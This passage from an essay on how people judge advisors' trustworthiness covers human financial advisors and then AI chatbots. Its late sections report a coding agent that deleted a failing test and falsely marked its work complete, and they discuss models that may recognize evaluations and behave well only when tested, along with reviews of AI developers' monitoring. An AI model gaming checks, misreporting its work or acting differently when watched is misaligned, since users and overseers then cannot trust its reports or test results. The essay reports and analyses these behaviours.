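Clients can make a cue unreliable in the same way. If Ruth and her neighbors drop every advisor who admits to needing to look something up, the only ones left will be those who never admit it, either because they know all the answers or because they have learned to guess.

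### If most people avoid lying

Machneva and colleagues acknowledge that most people are reluctant to deceive others outright. This is an important objection to the argument about easily faked cues, which depends on untrustworthy people faking any cue that benefits them. People often base their avatars on their real appearance and personality, and in earlier research by Fong and Mar, strangers judged extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from avatars somewhat accurately, with correlations of .10 to .24. In Levine and colleagues' experiment with the jar of money, even the least guilt-prone participants told the truth more often than not.

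Because of this reluctance, a cue can be informative even if it is easy to fake, so the strong claim that such cues are always worthless is false. Suppose all 70 honest advisors promise Ruth that they take no commissions, but half of the 30 dishonest ones are unwilling to tell such a direct lie. An advisor who makes the promise then has an 82 percent chance of being honest (70 out of 85), up from 70 percent.

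A dislike of lying gives much less support to cues that aren't statements, because a warm smile or expensive furniture may mislead Ruth without anyone having told a lie. Sincerity isn't enough either, since an honest self-portrait helps a judge only if honest people look different from dishonest ones. In the avatar study, over half of the creators returned all 50 points and most thought their avatars looked like them, yet the avatars were no guide to who would return the money.

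Averages also don't show who lies. The advisors who find it easiest to lie will make the false promise, and they are probably among the most dangerous. Competition may make this worse. If dishonest advisors who are reluctant to lie lose clients to those who aren't, and eventually leave the business, the remaining cheats will all make the promise. Ruth would then be meeting advisors who are much less reluctant to lie than the volunteers in most experiments.

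Ruth can make lying riskier by asking each advisor to sign a sentence such as "I will receive no payment for any fund I recommend to you." Doyle charges a flat fee and loses nothing by signing. Keller would have to give up his bonus, refuse to sign, or sign a false statement that Ruth could use against him in court.

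## How people weigh the cues of a human advisor

Even if both advisors sign Ruth's statement about payments, they may disagree about what she should do with her $80,000. Keller recommends an annuity, a contract that would turn the money into a fixed income for life. Doyle would rather keep it in bonds. Ruth needs an advisor because she can't work out for herself which option is right.

Plato's Socrates wondered whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

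### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Ruth can't check what Keller says about life expectancy and interest rates, but she may notice that Doyle has a reply to each of Keller's arguments, while Keller has none to Doyle's. Goldman thinks this would be a reasonable but inconclusive sign that Doyle knows more. This cue is relevant because expertise helps people answer objections. But Ruth meets the advisors separately, so the cue is available to her only if she carries each one's objections to the other. She then has to detect whether Keller answered an objection or changed the subject. At the utilization step, she may give too much credit for quick, smooth replies, which Goldman considers weak evidence because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Some philosophers have since objected that applying Goldman's criteria well itself takes expertise. For example, Ruth might have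 to understand annuities to know whether Keller's reply was any good.

She could also ask how many other experts agree with Keller. Suppose such experts are right 80 percent of the time, and Ruth starts out thinking that the annuity is as likely to be a bad choice as a good one. Once Keller recommends it, the odds that it is a good choice are

.8 / .2 = 4 to 1, or 80 percent

If a second expert independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the second expert is Keller's former trainee and repeats whatever Keller says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because he would agree whether or not Keller was right. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing whenever he is as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right. This is true even of a trainee who agrees with Keller only 40 percent of the time, if the rate is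 the same in both cases. If the second expert checks Keller's reasoning, and agrees 90 percent of the time when Keller is right and 60 percent when Keller is wrong, his agreement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

Ruth can therefore be misled by counting experts. Their opinions are usually available and easy to notice, but the relevance of their agreement depends on how they reached those opinions, and that information often isn't available. Goldman, for example, wouldn't side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

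Licenses, degrees and professional ratings are appraisals by other experts. Goldman regards them as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Ruth can look up a license in a few minutes and is unlikely to overlook one on a wall. Relevance is the weak step, because members of a field can certify one another even if none of them knows much. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that this is true of much of the mental health profession. Ruth may also fail at utilization by giving a certificate from a weekend course as much weight as one that took three years of exams.

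An advisor's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out about. Goldman says that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it makes sense, without other evidence, to believe the other. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs. To allow for an interest, Ruth has to detect it and judge how far it has shifted the advice. She will find it hardest to detect a bias that every expert in the field shares. Doyle's flat fee gives her no reason to prefer one fund to another, but Doyle and Keller both gain if Ruth believes she needs an advisor.

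Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence about an expert. But to score an expert's past answers, a novice seems to need the right answers, which she doesn't have. Goldman replies that a question can be too hard for a novice at one time and easy for her later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, Ruth can tell whether an air conditioner repair worked even though she couldn't have diagnosed the fault. Once she has verified one expert's record, she also has some reason to trust the people that expert trained or recommends.

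Track records are less relevant where luck has a large effect on results. Suppose one advisor's clients earn an average of one percentage point a year more than another's, while luck typically moves each advisor's results by ten points in a given year. After ten years, the better advisor would have the better record only 59 percent of the time. Fees and upheld complaints depend less on luck.

People also misread the records they have. In an experiment by Leong and Zaki, described in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), people predicting the price of a hypothetical stock relied on advisors more than the advisors' records warranted. Participants began with high expectations and learned more from results that confirmed them. This optimism disappeared when the experimenters gave people accurate expectations at the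 start. Leong and Zaki recommend publishing figures on how well advisors perform.

### Weight of advice

To measure how much people rely on advice, psychologists use the judge-advisor experiment. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then may revise her own. Suppose Ruth guesses that the annuity would pay her $100 a week. Keller says $140, and she changes her estimate to $112. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to Keller's figure that she moved:

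(112 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 12 / 40 = .30

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight measures influence, not accuracy. Ruth's revision cut her error from $20 to $8 if the annuity would really pay $120, but raised it from $5 to $17 if the annuity would pay $95.

Kämmer and colleagues report that people on average move about a third of the way toward an advisor's estimate (a weight of about .30), a tendency called egocentric discounting. They find it both in the early work that Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed in *Advice taking and decision-making* and in many later studies. A meta-analysis of 129 samples (17,296 people) found a somewhat higher average of .39. People often choose one of the two estimates instead of blending them, so these averages may not describe what individuals do. For example, if seven people in ten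 ignore Keller's figure and three adopt it, the average weight is .30 even though nobody moved 30 percent of the way.

In the meta-analysis, what judges had heard about the advisor best predicted how much weight they gave the advice. The weight averaged .48 when experimenters presented the advisor as a good source, such as an expert, .37 when they described the advisor neutrally, and only slightly less, .32, when they presented the advisor as a poor source. When judges knew nothing useful about the advisor, they gave the advice a weight of .35 on questions with a definite answer and .55 on uncertain or subjective ones. The judge's age, sex and national culture made no measurable difference, although the samples included few children or old people.

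Ruth has a harder task than these participants because she reads the word "expert" on Keller's own website, while they got it from an experimenter who had no reason to mislead them.

Other cues lead people to give advice more weight, whether or not they indicate that the advice is good. According to Kämmer and colleagues, people rely more on advisors who agree with one another, on friends, on people who resemble them, and on advice they have paid for. Charging for advice could therefore help Doyle, who bills Ruth, while Keller's advice seems to be free. People rely less on advice when they feel confident or powerful, or when they are deciding as part of a group.

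Jaquiery (2021) found moderate evidence that people who get no feedback also treat an advisor's agreement with their own opinion as a sign of good advice. This is sensible for someone who is usually right, but people who are usually wrong will tend to prefer advisors who make the same mistakes.

### Why people prefer confident advisors

Confidence is useful evidence when an advisor is well calibrated. An advisor who says she is 80 percent sure of each of 100 forecasts is well calibrated if about 80 of them come true and overconfident if only 65 do.

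Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. A Wake Forest University news release about this work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired him.

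The advisors had always predicted the same direction, so they were right equally often. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, explain that both were right about 18 stocks out of 24, and that the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to his confidence. Yet his confidence led students to think that he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that someone who sounds sure is usually right. In Funder's terms, the evidence was relevant and available, but the students failed at detection or utilization. They either didn't keep track of the results or remembered them wrongly.

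Another explanation is that the students were comparing the advisors one stock at a time. Suppose a stock has a 65 percent chance of rising, and the calibrated advisor says 65 percent while the overconfident one says 80. In 65 of 100 such cases the stock rises, and 80 looks closer to the truth than 65. In the other 35, the overconfident advisor is further off. His average squared error is .25 and the calibrated advisor's is .23, so he is slightly worse overall even though he looks better most of the time.

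Overconfidence of this size is also hard to spot. An advisor who always says he is 80 percent sure but is right 65 percent of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting at least 19 of 24 predictions right and looking well calibrated.

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues got a different result in a 2007 study of hypothetical eyewitnesses. According to Sah and colleagues, errors badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses but did less damage to unsure ones. All four steps succeeded here. Participants learned about the errors, noticed them, and held them more strongly against the confident witnesses. Tenney and colleagues later proposed that people presume an informant is well calibrated until they learn otherwise.

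### When checking is difficult

Sah and colleagues tested whether the availability of feedback could explain why these studies disagreed. They had 184 people estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. Each participant received advice from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen a full-body photograph. Some advisors were about 95 percent confident and others about 30 percent. For the first five photographs, each advisor was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the correct weight each time. After five more photographs, they rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5.

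| | Advisor was right five times | Advisor was wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| **About 95% confident** | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| **About 30% confident** | 3.67 | 2.84 |

As in Tenney and colleagues' study, confidence helped advisors who were right and hurt those who were wrong. Five photographs were enough to reveal the overconfidence because it was so extreme. An advisor with a real 95 percent chance of being right would miss five times in a row about once in three million tries. People also gave more weight to advice from accurate advisors (.84) than from inaccurate ones (.54), but the advisors' confidence had no significant effect on that weight.

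In a second experiment, with 377 people and only five photographs, Sah and colleagues varied the feedback. One group learned for free how accurate the advisor had been, another never learned, and a third could pay one lottery ticket to find out. That was half the most anyone could earn on a photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to unsure advisors |
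|---|---|---|
| Free | .72 | .63 |
| None | .93 | .60 |
| One lottery ticket each time | .77 | .54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, people gave a confident advisor nearly full weight whether he was right or wrong. This is a failure of availability, because participants had no way to learn how accurate he had been. Their credibility ratings were more cautious. They rated confident, accurate advisors 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when they could see that the advice was correct, yet they moved about as far toward those advisors' estimates in both cases. Credibility ratings can therefore understate an advisor's influence.

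In the group that had to pay, 53 percent of participants with an unsure advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one, so confident advisors' mistakes were more likely to go undiscovered. Relying on confidence, a poor cue, led some participants to skip the feedback that would have given them a better one. Those who never bought feedback gave confident advisors a weight of .83 and unsure ones .42, while those who did buy it gave both about the same weight. But participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have differed in other ways.

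Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisors knowingly sound more confident than they are because they expect to benefit. An advisor has little to lose by doing this if clients can't check the advice.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively tend to see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if their average confidence fell. Doyle varies hers when she answers some questions at once and says she must look up others, which helps Ruth tell which answers Doyle is sure of. Keller is equally confident about everything, so Ruth can't use his confidence to decide which of his answers to check.

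### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Suppose Keller tells Ruth that his firm pays him extra when a client buys an annuity. She has now detected a relevant cue, so only the utilization step remains. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that people may not discount advice enough when an advisor has a conflict of interest.

Ruth can know that Keller has a conflict of interest without knowing how large his bias is. Suppose he honestly expects the annuity to pay $120 a week but says $140 to make the sale. If Ruth gives his figure a weight of .50, she moves from her own estimate of $100 to $120. Suppose instead that he discloses the bonus and, feeling that he has warned her, says $150. Ruth is right to be suspicious and subtracts $10 for bias, but that leaves $140, and at the same weight she ends up at $120 again, no better off for the disclosure.

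These figures are invented, and researchers disagree about how often advisors react like this. Kämmer and colleagues report that disclosure made advisors' advice more biased in some later studies but had no effect on it in others. Advisors also gave more biased advice to several people, or to people they couldn't identify, than to a single identified person. Ruth might therefore get better advice from a meeting with Keller than from a newsletter he sends to all his clients.

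Disclosure can even make people follow biased advice more. Studies that Kämmer and colleagues review suggest three reasons. Some people take the disclosure as a sign of expertise, which is a mistake at the utilization step. Others see it as a request to help the advisor earn his bonus, or worry that refusing will look like an accusation. In the last two cases, Ruth may judge Keller's advice correctly and still follow it to avoid an awkward moment. Her trusting behavior would increase while her trust fell, and explaining the conflict more clearly wouldn't help. It would make more sense for her to decide at home after he has gone.

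People can also overreact to an advisor's conflict of interest. Kämmer and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which participants discounted high-quality advice because the advisor had a conflict. So telling people to be more suspicious of every such advisor would correct some mistakes and cause others.

### Is it worse to doubt someone's honesty or ability?

A disclosed bonus makes people doubt an advisor's morality, while hesitation mostly makes them doubt his competence. Experiments on the weight of advice have mostly varied how much the advisor knows and rarely measured how trustworthy or likable he seems, so they can't easily show which of these matters more. In one study that Kämmer and colleagues describe, people said they would choose advisors mainly for their competence, but were more likely to seek advice from someone who had expressed positive feelings toward them.

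*I'd rather call you dumb than shady, or wouldn't I?* (Graczyk, 2025) uses two games to compare trust in a stranger's morality with trust in a stranger's competence. In the trust game, the first player can send $5 to the stranger. The $5 then becomes $20, which the stranger either splits evenly or keeps. In the competence game, only the stranger's ability to succeed at a task matters.

The comparison is useful because both games can have the same odds. A player who only wants to earn the most on average should send her $5 if she has more than a 50 percent chance of getting $10 back, whatever that chance depends on. If people who see the same odds in both games send money more often in one, something other than their estimate of the risk must be affecting them.

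The dissertation's title suggests one possible explanation. Refusing to send money in a trust game implies that the stranger might be a cheat, which is arguably a worse insult than implying that he might fail a test. Ruth would probably find it easier to tell Keller that she doubts his knowledge of annuities than that she doubts his honesty. If she stays with him to avoid insulting him, her choice doesn't show that she thinks he is honest.

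Graczyk also examines how much people think a single act reveals about someone's morality or competence. Some invented figures show why it makes sense to treat the two differently. Suppose 70 percent of advisors are honest and 70 percent are competent. An honest advisor falsifies an account statement in one year in 1,000, and a dishonest one in one year in 10. A competent advisor makes a serious tax error in one year in 20, and an incompetent one in one year in 5.

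- After one falsified statement, the chance that the advisor is honest falls from 70 to about 2 percent.
- After one tax error, the chance that the advisor is able falls from 70 to about 37 percent.

Good conduct, by contrast, is better evidence of ability than of honesty. A year without a falsified statement reveals little, raising the chance that an advisor is honest only to about 72 percent. But if half of able advisors and one in 20 poor ones can solve a certain difficult tax problem, an advisor who solves it has about a 96 percent chance of being able. Ruth is therefore right to give more weight to one proven lie than to one mistake, and more to one impressive piece of work than to one honest year.

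### A wrong weight or poor information?

Psychologists often call egocentric discounting a mistake because averaging two equally good estimates, with a weight of .50, usually gives a better one. This follows from a simple formula. If Ruth's errors and her advisor's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

(Ruth's typical error)² / [(Ruth's typical error)² + (advisor's typical error)²]

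If Ruth and the advisor are both typically off by $20, the best weight for the advisor's estimate is 400/800, or .50. If the advisor is typically off by only $10, the best weight is 400/500, or .80. A weight of .30 is correct if the advisor's typical error is about one and a half times Ruth's.

People may have sensible reasons to give a stranger's estimate less than half the weight. They know the reasons for their own estimate but usually not for the advisor's, and they can't rule out that the advisor is biased. The table shows how far off Ruth's final estimate would typically be with different advisors and weights, if she is typically off by $20 on her own.

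| Advisor | Weight of 0 | Weight of .30 | Weight of .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as Ruth | $20 | $15.20 | $14.10 |
| Typically off by $10 | $20 | $14.30 | $11.20 |
| As accurate as Ruth, but with $30 of bias added | $20 | $17.70 | $20.60 |

Discounting costs Ruth only about a dollar when her advisor is unbiased and as accurate as she is. It saves her almost three dollars when the advisor is biased, and equal weighting then leaves her worse off than ignoring him would. So someone who gives a weight of .30 to an unknown advisor isn't necessarily reasoning badly. But in the weight-guessing experiments, participants believed their advisors had seen better photographs than they had, so a weight well above .50 made sense.

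We can tell whether a judge weighed her cues wrongly or just had poor information by asking whether she could have done better with the cues she had. Price and Stone's students had seen that the two advisors were right equally often, so it was a mistake to think the confident one had been right more often. Participants in the no-feedback group had only the advisor's confidence to go on. Sah and colleagues note that outside such experiments confidence often goes with accuracy, though sometimes weakly, so it was reasonable to give confident advisors more weight, though perhaps not as much as .93. The participants who could have bought feedback are harder to classify. By paying one ticket at the start, they could have learned something about the advisor before the other four photographs, but they couldn't know in advance whether it would be worth the price.

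Ruth can make it easier to check her own advisors by asking each of them to write down what the annuity would pay, how sure they are, and how they know. She can then ask the insurance company for a free written quote.

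## Applying the model to artificial advisors

Ruth's bank offers a free chatbot that recommends funds and answers questions about annuities. It has no face and no years in business, but Ruth still has to decide how far to rely on it. In *Towards Warranted Trust*, Schlicker and Langer (2021) proposed that people judge such systems much as they judge one another. Users can't observe how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues, and their accuracy depends on Funder's four steps. Schlicker et al. (2025) developed this idea into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, a theory that draws on other people's experiments. They say each of its concepts still needs testing.

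### One classifier, two patients

The model starts with system characteristics, which are all the facts anyone could in principle know about a system, such as how often it is right on certain data, what data its developers trained it on, which company built it, and what its screen looks like. These facts are the same for everyone.

Individual standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements, differ from person to person. Ruth's list for the chatbot might include getting the tax rules right, disclosing any payment the bank receives, and keeping her balance private. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system's characteristics meet a particular person's list for a given task at a given time. For example, a novice and an expert may both want a diagnostic system that does better than they would alone. The novice might accept one that is right 85 percent of the time,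 while the expert might require 95 percent. A system that is right 90 percent of the time would then be trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert.

People with identical standards can also face different levels of trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a program that classifies melanomas, a skin cancer, with 95 percent accuracy on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90 percent accuracy, the program meets only the first patient's standard.

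A single published figure would hide this. If nine in ten of the developer's test photographs show light skin, the overall accuracy is

(.9 × .95) + (.1 × .80) = .935

The patient with dark skin reads "93.5 percent," which is above her standard, so she relies on the program. The overall figure would stay at 90 percent or more as long as at least two-thirds of the photographs showed light skin. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment justified but inaccurate, because she used the available cues properly but lacked the one that mattered, the program's accuracy for each skin tone.

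### Ticks, crosses and blanks

Perceived trustworthiness is the same list, filled in by the user. Every box is blank before she knows anything about the system. She then ticks a requirement if she thinks the system meets it, crosses it out if she thinks it doesn't, and leaves it blank if she can't tell.

A user can misjudge a chatbot's trustworthiness at any of the model's four steps. Relevance fails if she relies on its humanlike manner, since a company can give one to any system, however bad. Availability fails if the developer never describes the training data. Detection can fail if that description is behind a faint hyperlink. At the utilization step, laypeople tend to weigh a few of their own experiences more heavily than large-scale tests, and early errors count for more than later ones. If the chatbot answers correctly 95 percent of the time, about 23 percent of users will still get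 at least one wrong answer among their first five, and they may think much worse of it than other users do.

Users also have to judge individual answers, and an overall assessment of the chatbot can't settle whether a particular answer is right. Even if Ruth knows that 5 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong, she still has to decide whether the answer on her screen is one of them.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that a person trusts a system once her ticks reach a threshold. If Ruth's list has ten equally important requirements and she ticks six, she would trust the chatbot if her threshold were five but not if it were eight. The threshold depends partly on a person's propensity to trust. Acting on that trust has a separate threshold, which depends on the stakes, so Ruth might ask the chatbot to explain a bond but not to invest her savings.

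Only the ticks count toward the threshold, so six ticks and four blanks produce the same trust as six ticks and four crosses. This ignores a difference that matters to Ruth, who can investigate a blank but learns from a cross what to guard against. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue that trust and distrust should be treated as separate dimensions in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey covering AI that explains its outputs. They see low trust as the absence of any expectation of good, and distrust as an expectation of harm. A user can therefore have a lot of both, and rely on a system while watching it closely. They acknowledge that few researchers have tested whether the two are separate.

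### When one assessment becomes the next cue

Most users never test a system themselves. With a bank's chatbot, for example, the developer tests the system, a certifier reads the developer's figures, a manager at the bank reads the certificate, and a customer sees that the bank offers the chatbot. In what Schlicker and colleagues call the trustworthiness propagation process, each party makes its own assessment and then produces something, such as a manual, label or review, that other parties use as a cue. The researchers call these secondary cues, as distinct from primary cues, which come from the system itself.

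Secondary cues save a lot of work, and few users have the expertise to do without them. But whoever supplies one may be lying, as Volkswagen was about its cars' emissions, or may be mistaken. They may also leave something out, to be brief or to protect a trade secret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 moles are melanomas. A program that labels every mole harmless is 95 percent accurate but misses all 50 melanomas. If the developer gives the certifier only the accuracy, the certifier can't discover that the program misses every melanoma without testing it.

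Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the developer's assessments of many systems correlate .80 with how trustworthy the systems are. The certifier's assessments correlate .80 with the developer's, the bank's .80 with the certifier's, and Ruth's .80 with the bank's. If each relies entirely on the one before, Ruth's accuracy is

.80 × .80 × .80 × .80 = .41

She may still feel surer than the developer did, because three organizations have approved the system. Their approvals add as little evidence as the opinion of Keller's trainee who repeats whatever Keller says. A certifier that runs its own tests adds new evidence and shortens the chain.

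Ruth can form a false impression even if nobody in the chain makes an error. The bank may want a chatbot that cuts costs and raises profits, and may correctly conclude that this one does. If its manager then calls the chatbot trustworthy, Ruth will probably assume that it meets her own requirements, though the bank never checked whether it does.

### A risk report and its reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's internal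 version, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who had only the public version could have read every page, weighed it correctly and still overrated the monitoring, because examples were missing. This is a failure of availability. The review partly corrects it, but it offers METR's conclusion in place of those examples, so readers have to judge METR as well. Some cues for that are in the review itself. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

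METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Ruth might likewise be safe with an advisor who would like to rob her but can't get into her account. Someone who hears only that outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic could mistake a finding about the models' ability for evidence of their integrity.

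In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing and can leave blank the items on their lists that they might otherwise have ticked wrongly.

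Two parties can also read much the same evidence differently. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who sees only one party's verdict can't tell how close the decision was.

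Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from one by an evaluator the company chose for being friendly. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make complete openness impossible. Ruth couldn't interpret most of this evidence herself, but she would still benefit if outside experts could, because an evaluator whose mistakes are easy to expose has more reason to be careful.

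### Cues that a designer chooses

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, focus more on how cues reach the user. In their model, MATCH, the underlying AI has attributes that make it more or less trustworthy. The system communicates cues about these attributes through the content it generates, the information it gives about how it works, and the ways people can interact with it. Users then process the cues, either by careful analysis or by mental shortcuts.

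People tend to use shortcuts when they lack the motivation or ability to examine something closely. Much of the evidence comes from research on websites. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar describe, people most often mentioned how a site's design looked. Another 109 people, studied in focus groups, relied on familiar names and other users' recommendations. People can also take a large number of links as a sign that a page is thorough. If the bank's chatbot attaches six links to an answer about annuities, Ruth may assume the answer is well researched without opening any of them.

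MATCH and the Trustworthiness Assessment Model are compatible but address different problems. Funder's steps help locate where a judgment went wrong. MATCH also covers the choice of what to show: somebody decided to show Ruth those six links, and could have done so whether or not they supported the answer. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend "expensive cues", which discourage deception by imposing a cost on the companies that display them. For this to work, the cost would have to be greater for companies with bad systems, as with Ruth's outside audit.

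Jacovi and colleagues proposed testing whether trust is warranted by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether users' trust changes. Researchers could give half of a group a good chatbot and the other half a worse one with the same interface. If both halves trusted their chatbots equally, either the difference wasn't visible in the interface or the users missed it. This experiment is much cleaner than any that could be run on human advisors, because researchers can't change how honest a person is.

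### What people said about an AI doctor

In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues conducted 51 interviews with 65 participants to study how people assess a virtual doctor built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. Some participants trusted it completely, many trusted it under certain conditions, and others did not trust it at all.

People differed partly because they used different benchmarks. Ruth would probably rate a virtual doctor poorly if she compared it with the physician who has treated her for thirty years, but she might think it excellent compared with searching the internet at three in the morning. Her benchmark affects which requirements she puts on her list and how strict they are.

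Participants also had naive theories, or everyday beliefs about how such systems work. One person may believe that computers never make careless mistakes, and another that they only repeat what they have read. The same fluent answer could then reassure the first person and worry the second. This makes utilization harder to measure. If fluency correlates .40 with trust among half of users and −.40 among the other half, and the halves are otherwise similar, the correlation across all users will be about zero, even though every user relied on the cue.

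The involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system was also crucial to participants' assessments, which supports the idea that people rely on earlier assessments by others. But people often don't know which cues they use, as in lie detection, so the interviews are better evidence of what people consider important than of how much each cue affected them. Because the interviews concern perceived trustworthiness, they also can't show which participants judged the virtual doctor correctly. Experiments that vary one cue at a time can measure its influence more directly.

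### Does software have benevolence or integrity?

Mayer and colleagues divided people's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. For machines, researchers often substitute performance (what a system does), purpose (why someone built it) and process (how it works). Performance applies easily to machines, since a program can be good or bad at recognizing melanomas.

Purpose is harder because it belongs to the builder. If the bank built its chatbot to sell the bank's own funds, the bank is the one that cares too little about Ruth. Liao and Sundar include benevolent intention among an AI model's attributes but set aside trust in the company that made it. Trust in the model's intention is hard to separate from trust in the company if the intention is the company's.

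Whether software can have integrity depends on what integrity requires. If trustworthiness requires goodwill, a program without goodwill can be reliable but not trustworthy. Hawley's account is easier to extend to software because it is based on commitments rather than motives. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own, to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then marked the conversion as complete in its summary. A human programmer who did this would have broken an implicit promise to report truthfully.

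Funder's model requires conduct that follows some pattern, but not a conscience, so it can apply to an AI agent even if only the company behind the agent can promise anything. A user who relies on a false summary from the agent loses just as much whether or not the agent can make promises, and her estimate of how often such summaries are false can be right or wrong. Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent. If that rate applied independently to each of a user's sessions, she would have a 64 percent chance of encountering at least one case in 50 sessions.

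Leaving out motives does make prediction harder. To predict what a human advisor will do, Ruth can ask what he cares about or fears. With a chatbot, she would need to know what its training rewarded. One chatbot may give balanced advice because its training rewarded accuracy, and another because testers penalized any sales talk they noticed. The two could behave identically until a customer asks about something the testers never checked.

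### Updates and tests

Keller's character probably changes slowly, but the bank can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight and keep the same name and screen. Six months of good answers would then have come from a different system. A program can also get worse without changing. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of software that detects viruses in patients and becomes less accurate as the viruses mutate. They suggest putting expiration dates on cues such as performance figures.

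An update can also make a user wrong about a chatbot's accuracy even if she is right on average. Suppose half the versions of a chatbot answer 80 percent of questions correctly and the other half 90 percent. A user who always assumes 85 percent is right on average but can't tell when the chatbot has gotten worse. Her trust lacks what automation researchers call resolution, meaning that it doesn't change when the system's trustworthiness does.

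In other ways, software is easier to assess than a person. A developer can put the same 10,000 questions to one version of a model, and the results apply to other copies of that version used in the same way. No one can rerun Keller's career to get a comparable test. A neighbor's good experience with Keller may also reflect a friendship built over ten years of golf, whereas a chatbot that treats all customers alike doesn't favor its friends.

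This advantage disappears if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Anthropic lists related limitations of its assessment: models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and relevant tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger. If a model recognizes a test, its behavior may reveal little about how it acts unobserved, just as Keller's behavior may reveal little if someone is standing beside him when he breaks the photocopier.

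Suppose 70 of 100 models are safe, and 95 percent of safe models pass a test. Unsafe models pass 20 percent of the time if they don't recognize the test and 95 percent of the time if they do.

| Unsafe models that recognize the test | Chance that a model that passes is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Half | 79% |
| All | 70% |

In the last row, passing is uninformative, and asking another 10,000 questions wouldn't help if the model recognized those too. Cotra raises the related concern that training may have taught models only to do well on published alignment tests. Studying real sessions, as Zhang did, partly avoids the problem because the agents were doing ordinary work, but it reveals misconduct only after users have been exposed to it.

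AI systems can still have stable traits. An AI that behaves well when it recognizes a test and otherwise takes shortcuts has a disposition, just as Keller does when he serves clients well until a fund pays him a bonus. Ordinary tests don't bring this disposition out, so judgment fails at the relevance stage.

### Can a fact depend on the user's standards?

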